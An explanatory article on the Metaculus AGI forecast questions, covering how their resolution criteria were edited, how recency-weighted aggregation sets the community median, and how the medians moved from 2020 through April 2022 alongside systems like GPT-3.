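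Yet Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of expertise (MMLU)?* (2020) was still open in a copy saved in November 2025, with 91 forecasters and a median date of 5 January 2026. That would make sense if the question also required a minimum score in every subject, as the general AI question once did.

The fourth condition uses APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems that Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues took from coding websites and published in 2021. They sorted the problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. A system must solve 90% of the interview problems, and the harder competition problems don't count. The score is "top-1 strict accuracy". "Top-1" means that the system submits one program per problem, instead of generating many and counting the best, and "strict" means that the program must pass every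 test.

The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems under these rules. Few developers still report APPS results, so it is hard to name the first model to reach 90%, or to be sure that any has. Strong indirect evidence comes from the ICPC World Finals, a contest for the best university teams with problems much harder than most interview questions. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve of the contest's problems, eleven of them on its first submission. The quality of the APPS tests may still be an obstacle, because tests that list only one of several valid answers will reject correct programs that give another.

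The two written conditions are no longer a serious obstacle to a system qualifying, although somebody would still have to run APPS and publish the score. The main obstacle is the robot requirement, followed by the Turing test. The question was still open in late October 2026.

### How the text has changed

The question opened on 23 August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU that September and APPS in May 2021, and Barnett's text describes the Ferrari kit as "circa-2021". Somebody must therefore have rewritten at least two of the present conditions, and probably the robot condition as well. Forecasts from the first nine months may concern a noticeably different definition, so comparing them with later ones requires caution.

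The title seems to have changed too, since one web address of the page still contained the phrase "first artificial general intelligence system" in August 2025. The link to the Ferrari guides in the Longterm Wiki copy is a more recent edit. It leads to an archived page dated 9 January 2025, so somebody added it after that, perhaps because the publisher had removed the original.

The MMLU condition has become easier to meet. In the version that Manifold preserves, a system needs at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. By 15 March 2026, only the average was required. Metaculus does not seem to have explained the change, but errors in MMLU are a plausible reason. They are especially common in virology, where the 2024 check found errors in more than half of the questions sampled. A model that averages 92% but gets only 60% in virology would fail the older version, even if most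 of its apparent mistakes were due to errors in the test, but would pass the newer one.

Metaculus also shortened the scale. The closing date was 24 December 2199 in the Metaculus copy from August 2025 and was unchanged in late October, but by the end of March 2026 it was January 2080. The Longterm Wiki copy slightly narrows the period in which the change could have happened, because its scale already runs from 2020 to 2079.

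No public explanation for this edit seems to exist either. It was not part of a general policy on AGI questions, since the weak AGI question still closes in 2200. With the earlier closing date, a resolution in July 2032 would come after about a fifth of the question's planned life instead of a fifteenth, so forecasters could gain three times as many points from being right. Users who think that AGI will never arrive can find out in 2080 whether they were right about the next few decades. The shorter scale may also have shifted the median slightly, because forecasters can no longer place probability on individual dates in the 22nd century.

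### Whether the definition is too strict or too weak

80,000 Hours criticises the definition as both too strict and not strict enough. It considers the conditions too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI. A system might do most remote jobs, or speed up scientific research, and still be unable to build a model car. Employers and governments would then face most of the consequences people associate with AGI while the Metaculus question stayed open.

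One defence of the robot condition is that many people use "AGI" for a machine that can match humans at manual work too. On that view, the condition belongs in the definition, and people who only care about office work should consult another forecast. This is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't justify the way readers use it. The forecast date may depend on how quickly robots learn to handle small screws, so it is of little use to someone who wants to know when AI could replace accountants.

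The charity also considers the conditions too weak, because none of them tests whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or produce new scientific ideas. Most of the tasks are short. An MMLU question takes a minute or two and an interview problem perhaps an hour, while an employee may spend months on a project whose aims keep changing. A system could answer short questions very well and still lose track of such a project.

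Barnett's adversarial test was meant to guard against this. According to *AGI When?*, a machine should find it extremely hard to pass such a test without broad knowledge, common sense and the ability to reason at least as well as people do. The kit also takes a hobbyist many hours, so it tests persistence to some extent. But the instructions lay out every step in advance, and the conversation lasts only two hours. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* treats even Barnett's stricter 2022 Turing test as necessary but not sufficient for AGI.

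A reader who commented on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by a group of successful forecasters, called the Turing test an odd basis for a definition of AGI. Judges might still find ways to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy. A machine that passed could also have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* reports a similar doubt from Bergen, who thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

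The commenter would rather see forecasts of economic growth, or of the first year in which the world uses over 30% more energy than in any previous year. Such figures are easier to verify, but they will probably lag behind what the best systems can do, as the commenter acknowledged for economic growth. A question about abilities can resolve as soon as a developer demonstrates them, which is useful to anyone who wants a warning before the economy changes.

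A Manifold market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in an April 2026 copy of the page. It had only seven traders, and its resolution depends on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI.

All of these arguments assume that forecasters answer the question as written. Some critics doubt this and suspect that many users forecast AGI in whatever sense they have in mind. The Longterm Wiki copy offers a little evidence for this suspicion. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might move the date and vote on factors listed by others. A war between China and Taiwan had the most votes, with 84, followed by strong regulation of AI companies in the United States, with 52. Others included funding, export controls on chips and progress on AI safety. None of the eight factors shown mentions robots or directly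 concerns any of the four tests. People who voted on a war may still have read the conditions, but if the robot is the main obstacle, its absence from the list is surprising.

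## How individual forecasts become one date

Metaculus combines the forecasts of about 1,800 people by averaging their cumulative probability curves, giving far more weight to the newest forecasts. It then takes the date at which the average curve reaches 50%. A few dozen people can therefore move the date a long way by updating their forecasts, even if nobody else does.

### The rule for a date question

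In more detail, the calculation goes like this:

1. Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and drops the earlier ones.
2. It numbers the forecasts by the time of their last update, from 1 for the oldest to *N* for the newest.
3. It gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*, where e is about 2.718.
4. For every date on the scale, it takes the weighted average of the probabilities that the users give to the event having happened by then.

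The result of the last step is called a mixture, and Metaculus reads the median date from it.

The AGI date is the median of a curve made by averaging users' forecasts, and it can differ from the middle one of the users' own dates. Readers could easily miss this because the Metaculus FAQ, which explains the numbering and the weighting, describes the result as a median of user forecasts. That description is accurate for yes-or-no questions. In one of the FAQ's examples, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is the middle value, 60%, rather than the plain average, 53%.

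Forecasters described the same weights in 2021, so they do not seem to have changed since then. Metaculus has changed several related features, including how users can refresh or withdraw a forecast. In its API, Metaculus now calls the community prediction "recency_weighted" and lists it as one of several "aggregations".

### The weight of the newest forecasts

With 1,800 forecasters, the weights work out as follows:

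| Forecasts | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| The newest one | 1.2% |
| The newest 10 | 11% |
| The newest 42 | 40% |
| The newest 85 | 65% |
| The newest 180 | 89% |
| The newest 500 | 99.9% |

The newest forecast has roughly 22 times the weight it would have if all forecasts were weighted equally, at about 0.06% each. The oldest 900 forecasts together have about three millionths of the total weight. The mixture is about as sensitive to individual opinions as an equally weighted average of 160 people would be. About 1,800 people have answered the question, but that number greatly overstates how many opinions determine the date.

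According to the FAQ, about √*N* people have to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. For 1,800 forecasters, that is 42 people, who would have 40% of the weight. Each person counts for more when a question has fewer forecasters, as in the first months of either AGI question. With 100 forecasters, the newest one has over 5% of the weight.

The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts, not the time between them. A forecast loses half its weight once about 58 other people have forecast after its author. That might take an afternoon after a major model release, or most of a year if nothing happens. In July 2025, Metaculus showed 1,663 forecasters on the weak AGI question. By October 2026 there were at least 1,750, so the newest 85 forecasts must all date from those fifteen months. An outsider can't tell from the page how many of them date from the last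 few weeks.

Recency weighting reduces the influence of outdated forecasts. Someone who forecast in 2021 had not seen GPT-4, and most forecasters who have not come back since would presumably say something different now. But the people who have just forecast are not a random sample of all forecasters. News of a striking AI system attracts people who are impressed by it, as may have happened when many new forecasters arrived in April 2022, while those who see no reason to change their forecasts do nothing, and their forecasts count for less. The community prediction can then move even though nobody has changed their mind. Some of the majority who stay silent may agree with the newcomers, but their old forecasts lose weight whether they do or not.

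Statisticians have proposed a more flexible method, which estimates when the forecasts last changed in character and gives most weight to those made since. It would keep more of the old forecasts in quiet periods. Metaculus does not seem to have adopted a similar method.

### Why the median can jump

A mixture can have two peaks with very little probability between them, and a small change in the forecasts can then move its median by many years. If 49% of the probability lies before 2032, 2% is spread evenly between 2032 and 2050, and 49% lies after 2050, the median is 2041, a date that hardly any forecasters consider likely.

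Two of the 1,800 people now return to the question after years away and put all their probability before 2032. Their forecasts are the newest, so together they have about 2.4% of the weight. That raises the probability before 2032 to 50.2%, and the median falls from 2041 to just before 2032. If they had instead put all their probability after 2050, the median would have risen to just after 2050, a difference of about 18 years.

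Recent real curves have been much less extreme. In the list Metaculus showed on 26 October 2026, a quarter of the probability on the weak AGI question lies in the 345 days before the median, and another quarter in the 790 days after it. If forecasters spread their probability evenly within those periods, a shift of two percentage points moves the median about four weeks earlier or nine weeks later. The curve for the general AI question is wider, so the same shift moves its median about eleven weeks earlier or almost six months later.

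In both cases the median moves further when opinion shifts towards later dates than when it shifts equally towards earlier ones, because probability is spread more thinly over the dates after the median. A six-month delay in the general AI date may therefore reflect no greater change of opinion than an eleven-week advance. If the median and both quartiles have moved in the same direction, people have probably changed their general view, but if only the median has moved, it may only have crossed a range of dates with little probability.

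### Other ways to combine the same forecasts

The choice of rule can matter as much as the forecasts. Take five hypothetical people, numbered by the time of their last update, who each spread their probability evenly between the starts of two years:

| Forecaster | First year | Last year | Weight under the Metaculus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest forecast) | 2040 | 2080 | 9% |
| 2 | 2035 | 2075 | 14% |
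| 3 | 2030 | 2050 | 19% |
| 4 | 2027 | 2037 | 25% |
| 5 (newest forecast) | 2027 | 2031 | 32% |

Four rules give these results, where 2030.5 means the middle of 2030:

| Rule | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with recency weighting | 2029.4 | 2033.0 | 2044.0 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 2030.5 | 2038.3 | 2052.5 |
| Middle value of the five people's dates | 2035.0 | 2040.0 | 2045.0 |
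| Average of the five people's dates | 2037.5 | 2043.2 | 2048.9 |

The medians are ten years apart, although both use the same forecasts. Most of the difference between the two mixtures comes from the order of the updates. If the five forecasters had updated in the reverse order, recency weighting would have made the date later instead of earlier.

The two mixtures also have wider ranges between their quartiles than the rules below them because they preserve the strong disagreement among these five people. Averaging the dates cuts that range from 22 years to about 11, which would suggest to a reader that the group is fairly sure of the 2040s. Yet two of the five think AGI will almost certainly arrive before then. Statisticians who have compared the two approaches find that each can be more accurate for different parts of a curve, so a narrower range is not always a mistake. When people disagree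 this much, though, the mixture seems the more faithful summary.

All these rules report a median, but some users have argued that Metaculus should report an expected value, the average of all outcomes weighted by probability. *Metaculus and medians* argues that a median hides the far end of a distribution, where the most serious outcomes may lie. That is a reasonable point about deaths in an epidemic, where the worst cases account for much of the expected harm. A reader replied that an expected value would be silly for the weak AGI question, and the July 2025 forecast supports this. It put 1.5% of the probability after the year 2200. The median is the same whatever later date that share represents, but the expected date is not. The share adds about four years to the expected date if it represents the year 2300 and almost fifteen if it represents the year 3000. If it represents "never", the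 median is still the same, but the expected date doesn't exist.

Metaculus used to compute a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with a good track record and corrected for habitual overconfidence or underconfidence. According to a comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the method's details were apparently not public. Users had to reach a certain level and spend "tachyons", the site's play currency, to see the forecast on an open question. The FAQ lists the Metaculus Prediction as deprecated since November 2024, and it is now available only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. On yes-or-no questions resolved in 2021, it did barely better than the community prediction.

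Weighting forecasters by track record may help less with AGI than with other topics, because users build their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Someone who forecasts elections and inflation well has shown care and good calibration, which should count for something, but almost nobody has been tested on forecasts of technology ten years ahead.

Another option is to ask only a few very good forecasters. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compares that approach with both Metaculus forecasts on yes-or-no questions. One reader asked how much recency weighting and stale forecasts affect the comparison. They could affect it a lot, because someone who has not updated for months makes up a fifth of a group of five, while the community prediction gives such an old forecast very little weight. Another reader wanted to compare groups of equal cost, since a few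 excellent forecasters may charge more than a large crowd of volunteers.

Nobody seems to have published the two AGI dates under each of these rules, and outsiders have had difficulty computing them. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus* leaves out questions on dates and quantities partly because the public log of such forecasts was incomplete. The effect of the rule on the AGI dates is not yet known, so the example above shows only how large it could be.

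### Medians from different questions

Aggregation causes another problem when a reader combines dates from several questions. The October 2026 list includes a question on the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, with a median of 28.1 months. Adding this to the weak AGI median of 3 September 2027 gives January 2030. The median for general AI, which must be able to assemble a model car, is 8 November 2030, so superintelligence would seem to arrive ten months before general AI.

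Few people can believe exactly that. The odd result arises partly because medians do not add up in this way when the distributions are lopsided. The upper quartile for the wait is 117 months, almost ten years, and a proper calculation would take those long waits into account. Another reason is that only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. According to another comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Metaculus forecasts on closely related questions can be inconsistent because different users answer each. Metaculus computes each community prediction separately, so contradictions that an individual forecaster could notice and correct can remain.

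### Forecasts that nobody updates

Some users forgot their forecasts years ago, but very old forecasts get too little weight to matter. Forecasts from a few months ago are a greater problem because they may predate an important model and still get substantial weight.

In February 2023 a post in *christian's Quick takes* announced a Metaculus button for "reaffirming", which resubmits a user's old forecast under the current date. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* explains that Metaculus added the button because some forecasts "grow stale". A reaffirmed forecast counts as recent again, which partly answers the objection that recency weighting discounts people who see no reason to change their forecasts, though only for those who visit the site and press the button.

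Metaculus has also introduced an expiry rule. By default, it withdraws a forecast that the user hasn't updated for 10% of the question's lifetime, after sending a reminder. The weak AGI question runs from January 2020 to January 2200, so a forecast on it expires after 18 years without an update.

The general AI question has an earlier closing date, January 2080, so its limit is about six years. Even that is too long to matter, because a forecast loses almost all its weight well before then if others keep forecasting. Users can choose a lower percentage in their settings, but 1% of the weak AGI question's lifetime would still be almost two years.

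### The scale and its end

Users draw their curves on a scale that Metaculus sets for each question. For the weak AGI question, the scale runs from March 2020 to 2200. In the July 2025 copy, 0.1% of the probability lies before March 2020, although forecasters had little reason to think weak AGI had arrived that early. This is presumably the minimum that the site adds beyond each end of the scale, and it is far too small to affect the median.

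Metaculus records such a curve at about 200 steps along the scale. If the steps are even, each covers almost eleven months on the weak AGI question's 180-year scale, but would cover less than four months on a 60-year scale. The site fills in the dates within each step, so a median of "3 September" is more precise than the curve it is calculated from.

Metaculus also allows logarithmic scales, on which the same distance covers a longer period the further it lies in the future. A bell curve that is symmetrical on such a scale has a long tail of late dates when converted to ordinary years. For both AGI questions, the upper quartile is further from the median than the lower quartile, as a logarithmic scale would produce. But people who expected AGI soon and thought a long delay was possible could reasonably forecast the same shape, so we can't tell from the shape alone how much the scale contributes.

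Shortening the general AI scale from 2199 to 2080 raises a similar difficulty, because the effect on the median depends on what happened to the probability between those years. Suppose that 8% of the mixture lay after 2080. If Metaculus moved all of it into the single category for "later than the end of the scale", the median would not have changed, since every date before 2080 would have kept its probability. If Metaculus discarded it and scaled up the rest, the median would have become earlier, by about nine months using the quartiles of August 2025, when the median was July 2032.

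Users' responses to the new scale could also have moved the date. People who draw a fresh curve may put less probability after 2080 when the scale ends there than they would if it ran to 2199. If the share after 2080 fell from 8% to 3%, and users spread the difference proportionally over earlier dates, the median would have moved about six months earlier. These percentages are invented, because the August 2025 copy shows only the 1.4% that lay after 2199. But a move of a few months in the general AI date across the winter of 2025 to 2026 could be partly a result of the edit, rather than entirely a response to news about AI.

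### Probability on dates that have passed

The weak AGI forecast recorded on 26 October 2026 gives some probability to dates that had already passed, a problem that becomes more common as a forecast date approaches. A quarter of the probability lies before 23 September, and adding a proportional share for the following weeks brings the total before 26 October to about 27%. Metaculus puts the upper quartile at 1 November 2029.

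Backdating could justify all of it, since the panel may eventually choose a model that is already out. But if nothing yet announced qualifies, the 27% is impossible and has to go. The remaining 73% then makes up the whole forecast, and its midpoint is later:

| Treatment of the probability before 26 October 2026 | Median date |
|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 3 September 2027 |
| Remove half | about April 2028 |
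| Remove all of it | about November 2028 |

These dates assume that probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile. More of it probably falls early in those two years, so the last two dates may be a few months too late. The published median would still be about a year too early for a reader who is sure no qualifying system exists.

Stale forecasts could account for at most 14 of the 27 percentage points. This limit assumes that nobody who had forecast by July 2025 ever returned. Their forecasts would then keep their weights relative to one another, so the July 2025 mixture would remain intact within the new one. With at least 87 newcomers ahead of it, it would have at most 34% of the total weight. It gave about a 40% chance to the period before 26 October 2026, so it could contribute at most 14 points. Many of those users must have returned, so the true figure is probably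 much smaller.

At least half of the probability on past dates therefore comes from forecasts made after July 2025. Some of these may also be stale, such as one from a user who in January 2026 expected weak AGI that summer and hasn't returned since. Others may be deliberate bets on backdating, which would fit with the arguments that existing models already meet most of the conditions. The public page doesn't separate the two groups. Metaculus could help distinguish them by showing the mixture of only those forecasts made in the last month, since any probability these put on past dates is less likely to be stale.

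Metaculus itself evidently does not remove probability on dates that have already passed. Removing it would be a mistake on this question, because it would rule out the possibility that the question later resolves to one of those dates. It would be harmless on a question where the event would be obvious at once, such as the first crewed landing on Mars.

Leaving probability on impossible dates lowers a forecaster's score very little. If a quarter of her curve lies on those dates, the rest is a quarter lower than it should be, which changes her logarithmic score by ln(0.75), or about −0.29. But the score is averaged over the question's planned life of 180 years, so a mistake that lasted until a resolution on 3 September 2027 would lower it by only about 0.001.

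### Forecasting without a prospect of points

The same arithmetic weakens every other incentive to forecast carefully. Someone who joined the weak AGI question on 26 October 2026 and forecast perfectly until it resolved at the median date would receive about half a percent of the score that the same forecasts would earn on a question that ran its full course. On the general AI question, which has a shorter full run and a later median, the figure is about 7%. Metaculus also has a "spot score", which rates the forecast that stands at one chosen moment. For the weak AGI question it lists that moment as 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so nobody who joined later can receive a spot score.

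Metaculus has tried to encourage long-term forecasting by grouping longer-term questions under medals that cover longer periods, a system described in *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* (November 2023). This makes sense for a question that takes five years to resolve, but it does little for one that closes in 2200.

Participation suggests that people don't answer the weak AGI question for the points. By October 2026, 755 people had forecast the highest score that an AI system will achieve on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark before 2027, a question that awards points within months. More than twice as many had answered the weak AGI question, though the comparison is rough because that question is years older. Interest in the subject doesn't guarantee careful work, however. A critic could still argue that people who expect no reward and no embarrassment choose dates that suit their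 mood, and that 1,800 such forecasts are worth no more than one.

More worryingly, people may forecast strategically. The dates appear in newspapers and policy papers, and an investor or someone who wants governments to act quickly might prefer an early one. The scoring rule does little to deter them, because so few points are at stake.

One user acting alone could barely move the date, but a small group could move it more than you might expect from the number of forecasters. The ten users with the newest forecasts have about 11% of the weight. If they each put all their probability before the median, the weak AGI date would move about three months earlier and the general AI date about eight months earlier. If they put it all after the upper quartile, the general AI date would move about a year and a half later. They would have to keep reaffirming their forecasts so that they stayed the newest,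 and sudden jumps by a group of accounts might attract attention. There is no public evidence that anybody has tried this. People could also want to move the date in either direction, since those who find talk of AGI overblown have a reason to prefer a later one.

Copying is probably more common than manipulation. A user who knows little about AI can enter a forecast close to the community prediction and expect a respectable score. Each copy adds weight to the existing curve, which slows its response to new information. If half of the newest 85 forecasts were copies, the other half would have only about a third of the total weight. On most questions, users can earn points by departing from the crowd's forecast when they spot a mistake in it. This limits copying on those questions, but hardly does so on these two.

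Researchers have looked for ways to score such questions sooner. One is to break them into shorter-term questions, such as what score AI will reach on a benchmark or whether a robot will assemble a certain object by next year, and see who does well on those. That would reward knowledge of AI, but getting from a benchmark to a date for AGI would still require judgement. Another is to score people on how well they predict the forecasts of a second, carefully chosen group who work independently. Organisers can do this within weeks, and it encourages participants to think hard about what well-informed people would conclude. It also rewards them for matching the second group's mistakes, which on a question about AGI might go undiscovered for decades.

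## 2020 and 2021: GPT-3, an early low and a return to later dates

The weak AGI question started in early 2020 with a median of about 2050. By August the median had fallen to 2032, and by October 2021 it had risen to 2047. The forecast on the general AI question, which opened in August 2020, also moved to later dates during 2021, but nobody seems to have published a dated figure from its first months.

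### The readings that survive

Few people outside Metaculus quoted either forecast before 2022. The only source for the first weeks of the weak AGI question is The Decoder, which reports the 2050 median and about 20 forecasters. With so few forecasters, recency weighting gives the newest forecast 13% of the weight and the newest five more than half, so the first median largely reflected the opinions of a handful of people.

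The low and the high come from an EA Forum discussion in April 2022. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the median had just fallen by six years, to 2036. In response, Greg Colbourn wrote that the median had been at a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. Another reader, AllAmericanBreakfast, put it at 2032 in November 2020.

None of them named the question, but it was almost certainly the weak AGI question. A six-year move to 2036 implies a start in 2042, and The Decoder gives October 2042 for the weak AGI question at about that time, compared with mid-2057 for the general AI question.

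Two readings from early 2021 fall between the low and the high. In *AMA*, Cotra (2021), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, answered questions about AI timelines. One reader put the Metaculus median for "fully general AI" at 2035, but the conditions quoted in the replies were from the weak AGI question. A week later, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, described the whole curve for that question.

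| Date | Median of the weak AGI question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Colbourn |
| November 2020 | 2032 | AllAmericanBreakfast |
| About 1 February 2021 | 2035 | A reader's question to Cotra |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Colbourn |

The values of 2032 and 2047 come from two readers' reports in 2022, and no archived copy of the page from 2020 or 2021 seems to be available to confirm them. However, the two readers agree about the low, and the values from early 2021 fit a gradual rise. The number of forecasters is missing for most of the period, but it had reached 284 by March 2022, according to another comment on Leong's post.

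### What GPT-3 showed forecasters

On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but its design was nearly the same. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern without further training. It could add two-digit numbers almost without error and write short news articles that readers could hardly distinguish from human ones, but it was unreliable at longer calculations and tended to contradict itself in long texts. Forecasters who had assumed that general abilities would require new ideas now had to consider that larger models, which a company could build just by spending more, might be enough.

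GPT-3 accepted only text, so it was far from meeting the four conditions of the weak AGI question. But the question required a single system to meet all four, and GPT-3 had shown that one program could do many tasks its developers had not trained it for.

Forecasters disagreed about how much GPT-3 mattered. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, a LessWrong discussion from August 2020, participants drew probability curves for when human-level AGI would arrive. One participant could imagine a scaled-up GPT-3 giving nearly human answers within a few years, but expected its successors to lack long-term planning. Another thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that current methods still lacked key insights. A third, who used a Metaculus definition of AGI, split the route from existing methods to AGI into three stages and gave them chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply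 to 1/4 for the whole route.

*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a follow-up post, notes that several participants gave some real probability to AGI from scaling GPT-3. Even so, a mixture of the participants' curves, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. That was 15 years later than the Metaculus median of the same month, probably in large part because "human-level AGI" is a more demanding target than Anthony's four tests. (It is a coincidence that the Metaculus median reached the same year in October 2021.)

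Cotra's answers illustrate how much a person's view of GPT-3 could change their forecast. She had written a draft report on when AI would transform the economy, with a median in the 2050s. She wrote that people who expected this sooner generally preferred a model in which a scaled-up GPT-3 would be enough. When an intern at Open Philanthropy added that possibility to her calculation as a separate hypothesis and left her other assumptions unchanged, the median became 2040.

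The Metaculus median fell even further, by 18 years, but it is unclear how much of this was due to GPT-3. No readings survive from between the first weeks of 2020 and August, so part of the fall may have come before the GPT-3 paper. The group of forecasters was also changing. *2020 forecasting in review* describes several tournaments that Metaculus ran on the Covid-19 pandemic that year, and some of the people they attracted may have gone on to answer the AGI question. So few people had forecast at the start that a dozen newcomers could have moved the median by many years without any news about AI.

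Still, GPT-3 is the most plausible main cause. *2020 forecasting in review* named GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as the year's two most impressive machine learning systems. Its author, a forecaster, had also asked GPT-3 to make forecasts and found them "pretty terrible".

### Which date was the 2020 median

The median forecast on the weak AGI question was 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had answered, and 2032 in August and November. Measured from early 2020, the median fell steeply over the following years, but in April 2022 it was no earlier than it had been in autumn 2020. The autumn figure is the better guide to what Metaculus users thought that year, since more people had presumably answered by then, though excitement about GPT-3 was unusually high at the time.

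80,000 Hours and others quote "50 years away" as the 2020 forecast. That figure comes from the general AI question and would mean a median of about 2070. It also appears in *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), a chart by the American investment firm ARK Invest based on Metaculus data. The chart shows the expected wait for general AI shrinking from 80 years to 50, then 34, 18 and 8. The definition printed below it includes the two-hour Turing test, so the chart refers to the general AI question. The final figure of eight years fits the early 2030s dates that others reported for that question in 2023.

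The chart's first value, 80 years, is harder to accept. ARK labels it the average before GPT-3, but the general AI question opened almost three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The weak AGI question existed before the announcement, but its first median implied a wait of only 30 years. ARK must have used another forecast or applied the label loosely to the general AI question's first days. The chart's 50-year value may have the same problem.

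A chart by a LessWrong reader also suggests that a median near 2070 didn't last long. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a post from spring 2023, the reader plotted the general AI medians since the question opened and fitted a straight line to them. The line fell by 5.5 years per year and would have met the current date in October 2025, which places it at about 2047 in December 2021, halfway through the record. A line fitted by the usual least-squares method passes through the average of its data, so if the points were evenly spaced, the median averaged about 2047 over the whole period.

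In spring 2022 the median was mid-2057, ten years later than that average. Readers of the plot also saw the median drift upwards throughout 2021, so it was presumably lower at the end of 2020 than at the end of 2021. A 2020 median in the 2040s or early 2050s would fit this evidence much better than 2070. The 2070 figure doesn't represent 2020 well, though the first few forecasters may well have produced it for some days or weeks.

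### Why the dates moved later in 2021

No forecaster seems to have explained at the time why the weak AGI date was moving later. Later explanations were mostly phrased as questions. In April 2022, for example, Colbourn asked whether the date had moved because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

This is plausible for the later part of the rise. GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, so at the same pace GPT-4 would have appeared in August 2021. Some people expected progress this fast. One participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread described a scenario in which "GPT-8" would understand language by 2025, which would require about one new generation a year. By October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3's release, GPT-4 had not appeared.

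But the median had already moved from 2032 to 2036 by 8 February 2021, too early for the absence of GPT-4 to have mattered. That four-year move reflected about as large a change of opinion as the eleven-year move that followed, because the February curve, with quartiles of 2029 and 2059, was much denser before its median than after it. If forecasters spread their probability evenly between the quartiles and the median, they gave weak AGI about a 36% chance of arriving before 2032, down from 50% in November. They gave it about a 62% chance of arriving before 2047, which fell to 50% by October. The two drops were about 14 and 12 percentage points, so roughly half the change of opinion had happened by February.

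The passing of time explains a little of the shift to later dates. The February curve put a 10% chance on weak AGI arriving within a few years, so perhaps two percentage points of that fell between February and October. When weak AGI had not arrived by October, forecasters could remove those two points and scale up the rest, which would move the median about one year later.

New forecasters could explain much more. If 250 people had answered by October 2021, the newest 16 had about 42% of the weight. If those 16 had given weak AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving before 2047 while everyone else stayed at 62%, the median would have moved from 2036 to 2047. Basil Halperin raised the same possibility for the fall of 2022 in a comment on Leong's post.

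The people who came to the question in the summer of 2020 had probably just read about GPT-3, and many were presumably impressed. Those who came later may have been more typical users of the site. Metaculus also opened a tournament on AI progress around the end of 2020, with $50,000 in prizes and questions that resolved within about six months. It may have brought in people who followed particular benchmarks closely and knew how much was still missing. If so, the low of 2032 was unusual, and the move to later dates in 2021 was partly a return to the views of a broader group. There is no public record of who forecast what, so this is a guess.

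Changes to the questions are a weaker explanation for the later dates, because the weak AGI date moved later without any lasting edit that made its four conditions harder. The general AI question's conditions were rewritten in May 2021 or later, possibly while its median was drifting later, so that edit could have contributed to the drift.

Some forecasters may also have moved their dates towards those in Cotra's report, which one participant in her discussion called by far the best work on the subject. If so, they overlooked that the report and Metaculus defined AI differently. Cotra thought 2035 was a reasonable median for AI as Metaculus defined it, and wrote that her best guess "may even be sooner".

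### Progress that did not bring the dates forward

The rise is surprising because researchers published strong results throughout 2021. In January OpenAI presented DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, and Google researchers described a language model with more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the summer OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. Codex solved 29% of a set of short programming problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. In October Microsoft and Nvidia announced a language model three times the size of GPT-3.

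One commenter on the 2023 plot was puzzled that the general AI date had drifted later in 2021 until around December, when it began to move earlier. He wrote that the year had "seemed in line with scaling expectations", with plenty of research showing that larger models kept improving. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify the month of the turn.

Forecasters who expected weak AGI by 2032 may already have counted on results like these, in which case the news gave them no reason to change their forecasts. But most of the results came from separate systems, none of which was close to meeting all four conditions. The public also couldn't try the largest models, whereas selected users had been able to try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020.

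The most relevant result for the video game condition came too late to affect the October reading. At the very end of that month, researchers reported that a program called EfficientZero, after only two hours of play, beat the human score on the median game in a set of 26 Atari games that did not include Montezuma's Revenge.

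## 2022: the largest fall

Between October 2021 and December 2022, the median on the weak AGI question fell by about 20 years, from 2047 to October 2027. More than half of that fall happened during three weeks in April 2022. The general AI date also fell steeply in April, from mid-2057 to 2045. It reached 2036 in July, rose again, and was 2040 at the end of October.

Several striking AI systems appeared in the same months, but they explain some changes in the forecast much better than others. A rush of new forecasters may account for much of the fall in April.

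### The readings and the new systems

More readings survive from 2022 than from the two years before, partly because one blogger kept checking the page. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) appeared on the blog New Savanna on 19 April, and its author added readings until December. The table combines these with readings from forum posts and The Decoder. A dash means that no reading seems to survive.

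| Date | New systems since the row above | Weak AGI median | General AI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | | 2047 | – |
| About the start of April 2022 | | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 | 2036 | – |
| 18 April | | 2033 | – |
| 20 April | | 6 February 2032 | 2045 |
| 21 April | | 30 January 2032 | – |
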